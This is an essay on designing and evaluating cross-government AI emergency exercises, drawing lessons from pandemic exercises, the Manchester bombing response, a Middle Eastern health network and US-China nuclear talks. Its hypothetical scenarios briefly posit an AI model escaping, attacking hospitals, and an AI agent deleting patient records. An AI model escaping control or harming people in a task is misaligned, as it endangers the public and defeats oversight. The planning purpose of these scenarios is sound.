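The organisers replied quickly, in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (24 January 2020). They wrote that they had modelled a fictional pandemic, had explicitly said that it was not a prediction, and were not forecasting 65 million deaths from the new virus. A notice at the top of the exercise's web page now describes the scenario as fictional and the material as a training resource.

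This was a good answer to people who feared the exercise was a forecast. It could do little to persuade those who believed the sponsors had caused the outbreak, because guilty sponsors would say the same thing. One of the seven recommendations had also been that media companies suppress false messages, so when social networks later removed posts about the pandemic, believers could treat the removals as part of the supposed plan.

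An AI exercise could easily attract the same suspicion. If a company pays for a game about an escaped model and one of its models then escapes, many people will wonder whether the company knew something. Organisers of public exercises can't prevent this, but they can make an honest explanation easy to find:

- They should put the word "fictional" on every frame of video and every page, since people will share clips without the introduction. This is especially important for mock news broadcasts, which Event 201 used.
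- Before play, they should publish a short dated note on why they chose the scenario, which real incidents it draws on, and what the sponsors were allowed to change.
- They should draft a statement for the day when something similar really happens, and decide who will answer questions.
- They should leave the videos online afterwards, because deleting them would look like hiding evidence.

Organisers who can't accept these risks may be better off holding a closed exercise and publishing a summary. A rehearsal of phone calls between duty officers doesn't need an audience, unlike Event 201, which needed one because its purpose was educational.

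### Polaris and Pegasus

WHO has since begun the regular practice that the earlier exercises lacked. In April 2025 it ran Exercise Polaris, a two-day simulation of a spreading virus. The exercise tested the Global Health Emergency Corps, a new arrangement for sending experts where they are needed and coordinating the leaders of each country's response. The Independent's *WHO tests the world’s pandemic response with fictional ‘mammothpox’ outbreak* reported that more than 350 health emergency experts took part. They came from over 15 countries and more than 20 regional agencies and other partners, according to *WHO brings countries together to test collective pandemic response* (2025).

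A second exercise followed on 22 and 23 April 2026, this time with a fictional bacterium. EMPHNET's *Practicing today for tomorrow’s emergencies* reports that 26 countries and territories and 600 experts took part, and that each country activated its own emergency coordination structure. WHO (2026) says that the exercise built on countries' recommendations from the first and that the series is now a multi-year programme.

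This is a better model than Event 201 for helping officials get to know their foreign counterparts. The players are people who would work on a real outbreak, and they can meet the same offices again a year later. The public can't yet tell whether the second exercise tested fixes for problems found in the first. There seems to be no published list of what failed in 2025 and what worked in 2026, and the growing number of participants doesn't show whether those problems were fixed.

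WHO also runs a narrower exercise every year in the Western Pacific. *Getting ready for the next pandemic* (WHO, 2025) describes 31 countries and areas practising the communications that the International Health Regulations require. An AI incident channel could start with a similarly modest exercise.

Britain's Exercise Pegasus was meant to correct several faults in Cygnus. Its three main days, on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025, covered the emergence of a disease, its containment and efforts to limit its harm, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records. Players could therefore try to stop the outbreak before it had spread everywhere. The cause was a new enterovirus, from a group of viruses that usually cause mild illness, so existing plans for influenza or Covid-19 didn't fit it exactly. HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped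 up in new strategy* reports that every government department, the devolved governments and local emergency partnerships took part.

Pegasus retested at least one weakness that Cygnus had exposed, social care's inability to cope with a severe pandemic. The Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025) said that officials were writing a pandemic plan for social care and would test it in Pegasus, then improve it.

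The government also used early findings to help shape a new pandemic strategy before it had published a report on the exercise. The strategy, backed by about £1 billion of investment in health protection, promises a draft law covering all kinds of pandemic, better services for mass testing and contact tracing, and larger stocks of laboratory chemicals, National Health Executive reports. This response came much faster than any that followed Cygnus. But the inquiry had already called for several of these measures, so without the exercise report nobody outside government can tell which came from Pegasus.

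That report is late by the most natural reading of Hallett's deadlines. Live play ended on 5 November 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Disease Control* (2025), so a report would have been due in early February 2026 and an action plan in early May. Parallel Parliament (2026) records that a government spokeswoman told the House of Lords in January that the findings would appear "this winter" and a final phase on recovery would follow in the summer. The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* then gave the date as "winter 2026". If the deadlines run from the end of the recovery phase, the government may still be roughly on time. The full report did not seem to be out by early December 2026.

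Organisers of an AI exercise can avoid this ambiguity by giving a calendar date, since "winter 2026" could mean February or December. They can also set a separate deadline for each phase, counted from the day it ends.

### A follow-up page for an AI exercise

The page below is a hypothetical example in which the Tessel exercise ended on 13 March. The after-action report is due on 13 June, the action plan on 13 September and a second exercise the following March. A real page would name each owner and a deputy. If another emergency takes the owner's staff away, the deputy has a week to give the other governments a new date, so the work can't stop for a year without anyone noticing.

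| What went wrong | Repair and owner | Due | Money | Test that closes the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vella couldn't get a court order at night | A rota of duty judges; head of Vella's court service | 1 September | Overtime from the court budget | A judge hears a fictional application within an hour of an unannounced evening call |
| Vella's duty officer misread a request to keep records | A form with separate lines for facts, request and deadline; head of Norland's duty office | 30 April | None | Officers in all three countries correctly restate three sample warnings |
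| The incident might cut off ordinary phones and email | A second route between duty offices; Estmark's telecommunications director | 30 September | Equipment, which each country buys for itself | The offices exchange a warning without using ordinary networks |
| Governments couldn't check what Tessel told them | A shared team of five engineers; director of Estmark's AI security institute | Decision by 13 June, team by 31 January | Five salaries, split three ways | The team finds a fault that organisers have hidden in a test model |
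| Norland couldn't make Tessel hand over its technical description | A draft law with protection for trade secrets; Norland's chief legal adviser | 31 December | Two lawyers for six months | Players repeat that part of the scenario under the draft law |
| The three governments made conflicting public statements | A joint statement; rejected by Vella, whose ministers want to speak first | Closed on 13 September | None | Instead, each government practises sending its statement to the others 30 minutes before release |

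## Judging whether the exercise built expectations and contacts

A year after the Tessel exercise, the three governments can easily check whether Vella has a judge on call at night. It is harder to tell whether officials in Norland now know what Estmark would do in an emergency, or whether they would call anyone there. Many sponsors just ask the players if the day was useful. Players nearly always say yes, so their answers don't help much in deciding whether to pay for another exercise.

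Organisers can get better evidence at little cost by measuring how well delegations predict each other and counting how many participants are still in touch months later. They have to prepare both tests before the exercise, because participants cannot reliably remember afterwards what they used to expect.

### Ten predictions

The exercise team writes ten short incidents, each with four possible first responses. In one, an AI agent from a Norland company deletes patient records at a hospital in Estmark. Estmark could first call Norland's government, call the company, tell the public or block the company's services. Each delegation privately marks what its own government would do and what it thinks the other government would do. A prediction counts as a match if it agrees with the other delegation's answer about its own government. The delegations repeat the test after play, as does a second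 group of officials in each country who read the briefing but did not play.

Suppose Norland's results look like this:

| | Matches before | Matches after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norland's players | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Norland's readers | 4 | 6 | 2 |

Random guessing would produce 2.5 matches on average, so Norland's initial four was only slightly better than chance. Norland later rose to seven, a gain of three, but the readers gained two from a document, so playing seems to have added only one.

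There are other possible explanations for the rise:

- **Luck.** Suppose Norland's players learned nothing and had a 55 per cent chance of matching each answer both times. They would still gain three or more matches about 13 per cent of the time. If all six pairings among the three countries went from four to seven, luck would be a much less likely explanation.
- **Estmark changed its answers.** Its delegation may have moved towards what Norland expected. To check, organisers can compare Norland's second predictions with Estmark's first answers. Some convergence is welcome, since it may mean the delegations have found a focal point, but it could also be politeness that wears off on the flight home.
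- **Norland learned to predict six people.** Estmark's delegation may be more cautious than its government. Organisers can score the same predictions against the answers of Estmark's readers, who never met anyone from Norland. If seven matches become four, the players got to know each other but learned little about each other's governments.

The last check is probably the most useful, because the case for exercises depends on the assumption that officials can learn something about a whole state from knowing a few counterparts.

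Players should also write down how sure they are of each prediction. If Norland's players were 50 per cent sure on average before play and got four out of ten right, they were overconfident by 10 percentage points. If they are 90 per cent sure afterwards and get seven right, they are overconfident by 20 points. Their predictions have improved, but they are also more likely to rely too heavily on a wrong one.

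### Who still talks after two years

To measure contacts, organisers can ask every player, six and twenty-four months after the exercise, which foreign players they have communicated with about work since the last survey. Holiday greetings and messages arranged by the organisers don't count. A pair counts only if both people name each other. The organisers should ask the same question before play, since some players will already know each other, and they should ask the readers too.

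Staff turnover limits what the later survey can find. If 70 per cent of officials stay in their jobs each year, a given official has a 49 per cent chance (0.7²) of still being there after two years. If departures are independent, the chance that both members of a pair are still there is about 24 per cent (0.49²).

| Time since the exercise | Both people still in their jobs | Pairs left out of 40 |
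|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 70% | 28 |
| 1 year | 49% | about 20 |
| 2 years | 24% | about 10 |

An exercise looks much better in a survey at six months than in one at two years, even if everyone involved is still on good terms.

Contacts between offices last longer than contacts between individuals because a successor can take them over. Suppose that 30 per cent of officials leave their posts each year and nine out of ten of them hand over the contact properly. Each office then has a 97 per cent chance of keeping its side of the contact each year (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9). The chance that both offices keep it for two years is about 89 per cent (0.97⁴).

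When an official who took part in the exercise leaves, the successor inherits a phone number and a procedure but not the trust. A new duty officer who hasn't spent a day arguing with a counterpart won't know whether the counterpart's "we are looking into it" means an hour or a week, and is less likely to admit over the phone that their own ministry is confused. A short call in which the departing official introduces the successor preserves some of this familiarity and trust, and is easy to arrange if it is part of someone's job.

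Low counts are hard to interpret because officials may have had no reason to call. Organisers can ask officials for the most recent example of a contact that helped, and compare the survey answers with the results of test messages.

### What staff said after the Manchester bombing

Health services have rehearsed emergencies far more often than governments have rehearsed AI ones, yet most of their evidence on these exercises comes from surveys of participants. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 15 studies that could help public health agencies design exercises. Ten of the studies each described a single exercise, mostly through participant surveys and the organisers' own reflections. Only two gave enough information to meet every item on the reviewers' quality checklist. The reviewers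 say that research on how exercises affect real emergencies is underdeveloped.

*Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports a typical result, with more than 85 per cent of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreeing that a tabletop exercise had left them better prepared. They may have been right, but the survey measured how they felt at the end of the session. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* makes the broader criticism that the United States had spent well over $20 billion on health security since 2002 and had many anecdotes about better responses, but little systematic data.

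One study did follow staff from exercises to a real disaster. In March 2017, health workers in Manchester took part in two exercises. Elsa, a tabletop for 108 people, covered two simultaneous incidents with about 400 casualties. A week later, in Socrates, staff sent 187 simulated casualties through the region's hospitals in real time after an imagined attack on the airport. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and 116 others needed hospital treatment.

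*The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 86 people who had responded to terrorist attacks in Britain in 2017, 79 of them in Manchester. Thirty-six had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not.

| What staff rated | Exercised | Not exercised |
|---|---|---|
| Their own training for the incident | 3.61 | 3.06 |
| Their own response | 4.06 | 3.94 |
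| Their organisation's command and coordination | 4.33 | 4.30 |
| Its internal communication | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Its external communication | 3.42 | 3.64 |

Of the 18 measures the survey compared, only the one in the first row showed a statistically significant difference between the groups. People who had practised felt better prepared, but they didn't rate their response as any better.

Skryabina and colleagues conclude that they have "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response. This claim is too strong, because all the evidence is volunteers' own accounts of themselves, given months later. Several of the researchers also worked for Public Health England, which had helped test the region's new casualty plan in the exercises.

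The interviews are better evidence. The region used that plan, still a draft, on the night of the bombing, and one responder said commanders wouldn't have trusted it without Socrates. Another had learned in the exercise to keep operating theatres free for head injuries, and did so. Staff who had missed the exercises said they were glad to work beside colleagues who had attended. If those who attended helped those who hadn't, comparing the two groups would understate the benefit.

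The practical exercise seems to have helped more than the discussion. When asked, 24 of the 28 people from Socrates said it had made a difference to their response, compared with five of the 13 from Elsa, and three of those five had attended both. The numbers are small, but they are a reason to worry about relying only on a tabletop to prepare for an AI emergency. One person also doubted that the training would have worked as well after six months, and the gap between an AI exercise and a real emergency may be much longer.

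To measure performance directly, researchers would need records, such as how many minutes each patient took to reach a suitable hospital, from hospitals that had rehearsed and hospitals that hadn't. Organisers of AI exercises can time how long a duty officer takes to give a useful answer, then compare offices that took part with offices that only received the phone list.

### Israel, Jordan and the Palestinian Authority

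In a rare case, health officials from Middle Eastern governments in conflict exercised together and later cooperated in practice. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* (Dausey and Moore, 2014) describes 12 influenza exercises that Dausey and Moore ran from 2006 to 2008, using RAND's Day After method, with 558 participants. Three of the exercises involved several countries. In August 2008, 32 people took part in a two-day exercise for Israel, Jordan and the Palestinian Authority.

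Only 59 per cent of participants rated it good or excellent, compared with at least 86 per cent for each of the other five exercises that used rating scales. Eight months later, swine flu began to spread around the world. On 27 April 2009 the three health authorities held an emergency teleconference, and by 1 May they had agreed to coordinate border screening, laboratory tests and public messages. They exchanged daily reports of new cases until mid-July.

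An exercise can be useful without being popular. A sponsor who had relied on the satisfaction survey might have cancelled the series just before it proved its worth. Perhaps the participants were unhappy because the exercise was difficult, or because they found it hard to spend two days with those neighbours.

The agreement also can't be credited to the exercise, because the three authorities had been building a disease network since 2002. *Enhanced Surveillance for Detection and Management of Infectious Diseases* (Leventhal, Ramlawi and colleagues, 2013) describes how the network worked before any exercise took place. At a meeting in Istanbul in December 2005, each health ministry named a contact. When Israel found bird flu on a turkey farm near Gaza in March 2006, officials immediately phoned the Palestinian and Jordanian contacts. Six days later, an Israeli laboratory confirmed the virus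 in samples from Gaza. Israeli and Palestinian officials met at the crossing that day and arranged for Israel to send protective equipment and antiviral drugs.

The contacts existed before the exercise. Leventhal and colleagues, who include officials from all three health authorities, credit both the trust they had built and the plans they had exercised. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with a similar network that never held an exercise. Most plausibly, the exercise gave people who already spoke to each other a chance to practise something harder.

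The network also lasted. It held ten emergency online meetings during the pandemic, according to CORDS's *Responding to Covid-19 in the Middle East*. Regular joint work, such as tracking salmonella, gave its members a reason to call each other between emergencies. An AI incident channel could give its officers a similar reason by having them exchange monthly reports of minor incidents.

### Fifteen years of American and Chinese nuclear talks

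The United States and China are a harder test, because each prepares for a possible war with the other. From 2004 to 2019, their experts held 22 meetings on nuclear weapons, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii. Serving officials and officers attended in a private capacity, which made the talks Track 1.5. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency paid about $5 million in total, or roughly $227,000 a meeting. In *Taking Stock* (Roberts, 2020), participants from both countries review what the talks achieved.

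Santoro and Gromoll (2020), in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China*, estimate that participants needed three to five years to trust each other enough for candid side conversations. Agreeing on basic terms took four to five years. To the Chinese, for example, "deterrence" suggested blackmail, so they looked alarmed when Americans said they wanted to strengthen it. Tabletop exercises and small groups were especially useful for getting the Chinese to speak freely. Both writers took part in the talks and Santoro helped organise them, so they have some reason to judge the talks favourably, but they also describe the failures.

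The talks did teach participants to understand each other. In 2008 the Chinese experts argued in front of the Americans about whether China should keep its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. They explained that the leadership had decided to improve the quality of its forces before considering large increases in number. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general, writes in Roberts's volume that meeting nearly the same people so often built personal trust. She also thinks it improved the advice both governments received.

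The governments did much less with that advice. By 2009 the experts had a long list of each country's misperceptions of the other, but found that leaders had little interest in correcting them. The Chinese experts apparently agreed unanimously that Beijing should accept an American invitation to official talks, and the Communist Party refused. Roberts, a former Pentagon official, is just as critical of Washington, which he says hadn't adapted its policy to what it learned. His list of the dialogue's successes includes no crisis in which officials used a contact they had made there.

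The Americans' knowledge of Chinese restraint also went out of date. The first public evidence that China was building more than 100 new missile silos appeared in June 2021 (Santoro, 2022, *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*). The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026) puts the Chinese arsenal at about 600 warheads and projects 1,000 by 2030. The Chinese experts may have described policy honestly in 2008, before their leaders changed it. Roberts was already asking in 2020 whether the old logic still held. Someone who had stopped attending in 2010 would have missed that warning and could have believed for a decade that their knowledge was current.

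The two sides give different but compatible explanations for the end of the talks. China postponed the 2018 Beijing meeting, saying new American sanctions on a military department and its head made this necessary. It also sent less senior people to Hawaii. The Pentagon agency ended its support in 2019. The Americans were frustrated that China kept refusing official talks, and some felt they had to carry out their threat to stop the unofficial ones. Yao points to the Trump administration's hostility, visa problems and the harassment of Chinese participants at American airports.

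The talks were only partly durable. They lasted 15 years, a long time for such a project, and usually survived quarrels over American arms sales to Taiwan. While they were still going on, *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China* (Wheeler, 2014) sensibly advised continuing them without expecting too much. In September 2020 a dozen experts from each country still came to an online workshop to review the dialogue. This shows they were willing to talk, but the meeting wouldn't count as a contact in the two-year survey because an organiser had arranged it. The channel was weakest once relations had turned dangerous, because it depended on one American sponsor and on Beijing's permission to attend.

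A forum's survival alone doesn't prove much either. *The Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue Convenes for the 28th Year* (Shingler, 2020) reports on the July meeting of another Track 1.5 forum. Participants came from the United States, China, South Korea, Russia and Japan, but none came from North Korea, probably the country they most needed to hear from.

The organisers of the nuclear talks began without clearly defined objectives, so people who disagree about whether the talks succeeded have no agreed standard for judging them. The organisers of a series of AI exercises can avoid this by setting targets before it starts. For example, they could aim for the players to gain at least two more matches than the readers, and for at least 80 per cent of the offices to still answer each other's test messages after two years.

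### Does confidence rise from below?

The American and Chinese sides in the nuclear talks disagreed about where confidence has to start, which matters for every exercise among mid-level officials. The Americans argued that working-level cooperation builds confidence that gradually spreads upwards. The Chinese thought confidence had to start with the leaders, and that working-level cooperation without it could backfire. They cited exchanges between the two countries' nuclear laboratories in the 1990s, which ended in American accusations of spying.

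The Middle Eastern network supports the American view. Leventhal and colleagues attribute its success partly to the fact that it grew from the bottom up, through health officials who dealt with each other directly. But a virus threatened all three populations and nobody gained by hiding it, whereas nuclear experts discuss weapons aimed at each other's countries. The later history of the nuclear talks looks more like what the Chinese expected, since the experts agreed but did not persuade the leaders.

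An AI emergency could resemble either case. If a model escapes and attacks everyone's hospitals, technical staff may cooperate as the health officials did. If one government suspects the other of stealing the model, staff will probably need permission from above before they can say anything useful. Organisers should therefore ask leaders in advance for a standing instruction that duty officers may answer and exchange basic facts in any AI incident, whoever is under suspicion.

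### Four objections

**Exercises create false confidence.** Officials spend a day with six employees of a foreign government and come home thinking they understand it. The Manchester survey and the Chinese build-up both make this a serious worry. The best reply is that officials will form expectations of a foreign government anyway, and without an exercise they will base them on newspapers and old prejudices. An exercise at least lets them test their expectations on someone who can correct them. But this works only if the organisers show delegations which of their predictions failed, and an exercise without that step may do more harm than good.

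**Rehearsing a conflict may make people more hostile.** Players who spend a day planning how to answer a rival's attack may more readily see the next accident as an attack. In the nuclear talks, Roberts found that China heard American messages about deterrence well enough, but Chinese experts widely dismissed American assurances about missile defence. This suggests that threats were easier to convey than reassurance.

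Defenders can answer that the suspicion already existed and that polite meetings do not reduce it. Roberts counts the dialogue's most difficult moments among its best, because the experts learned to discuss what really divided them. The prediction test can help settle the question for a particular exercise. If Norland wrongly expected Estmark to retaliate in two incidents before play and in five afterwards, the exercise has made Norland too suspicious, and the organisers should switch to a scenario with a shared problem.

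Officials who attend an exercise for the publicity may still learn who makes decisions on the other side. One objection is that these events are all diplomatic show, because a government can send a delegation, pose for a photograph and use the event as proof that it takes AI risks seriously. It can also use unofficial talks to put off official ones, as some Americans came to suspect China of doing. The most persuasive answer came from the Chinese participants in 2020, who said that unofficial talks had many uses and that people shouldn't let the best become the enemy of the good.

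That is a good reason to accept the first invitation, but a weaker reason to pay for the tenth meeting. Sponsors can look for small actions that take some effort from a government, such as answering an unannounced test at night or sending the same office again next year. When a government starts sending lower-ranking participants, as happened at the last nuclear meetings, it is an early sign that the government has lost interest.

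**Exercises take time from treaty work.** Few people understand both AI and a rival government, and those who join an exercise have less time to work on verification rules. Roberts found a similar shortage in the nuclear talks, where few American experts had thought about cyber and space weapons in relation to China.

Supporters can reply that treaty work often isn't available. Beijing turned down official nuclear talks for years, so the experts in Hawaii weren't neglecting a negotiation. Unofficial work can also feed into treaties. Li Bin, a Tsinghua professor who contributed to Roberts's volume, says that wide official and unofficial contact between experts significantly helped to prepare the nuclear test ban treaty and the 2015 Iran deal. The objection is right when serious treaty talks are under way and the same five people would have to work on both the talks and the exercise. In that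 case, the exercise should test a clause that the negotiators are arguing about, or be postponed.

### Two years or fifteen

How a government should divide its effort depends partly on when it expects dangerous AI. Regular exercises produce benefits slowly. If a new series of exercises between rivals develops like the nuclear talks, participants will need about four years to become candid and agree on terms. American and Chinese experts have discussed AI since around 2018, so they have a head start. Their governments first held official talks on it in May 2024, but didn't agree on a continuing dialogue until September 2026.

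Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance of a serious AI emergency within two years, and that the risk is the same every year. It should then put the chance of one within four years at 1 − 0.5², or 75 per cent. A government that sees an even chance within fifteen years should put it at 1 − 0.5^(4/15), or about 17 per cent. The first government would probably face an emergency before a new series of exercises had built much trust, while the second would probably have time to benefit from the series.

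The shares in the table are judgements, since nobody has measured how much an hour of each activity is worth.

| | Expects danger within two years | Expects it in fifteen |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis preparation | About three quarters of the effort | About a third |
| Regular exercises | About a quarter | About two thirds |
| What to prepare first | Legal powers, tested contacts and draft terms for a halt | The same list, in a shorter version that officials review every year |
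| Kind of exercise | A short one every six months, to test the contacts and the draft | One a year, with the host and the threat changing |
| Foreign partners | Governments and experts who already talk to each other | Rivals too, starting with a shared list of terms |
| Contacts | The people in the jobs now, and their deputies | Offices, with a formal handover |

The government with the short timeline should still hold some exercises, because it has no other good way to find out whether its draft is unworkable. It can also benefit from personal contacts. In about half of all pairs, both people will still be in their jobs after a year, and a second exercise can replace the pairs that have been lost. The government can't create trust with a rival from nothing, so it should brief the retired officials and academics who already know the other side and rely on the trust they have built. The health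 officials named as contacts in Istanbul were at work within three months, but they had already been meeting for three years.

For the government with fifteen years, individual friendships hardly matter, because almost no two friends will both still be in their posts at the end. The offices, the shared terms and the habit of meeting can last if more than one sponsor pays for them. Such a series of exercises needn't be expensive. *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)* (Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues, 2025), a review of hospital exercises, found that cheap simulations can produce many of the same learning benefits as full-scale ones.

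Either government may be wrong about the date. If the one that prepared for two years has fifteen, it will have some outdated drafts and a late start on building relationships. If the one that planned for fifteen has only two, its officials may be on friendly terms with their foreign counterparts but still have no legal power to shut down a data centre. The second mistake is worse, and avoiding it takes a few lawyers and a tested phone list. Both governments should therefore finish the basic crisis preparations in the first year and use their forecasts to plan the remaining time.
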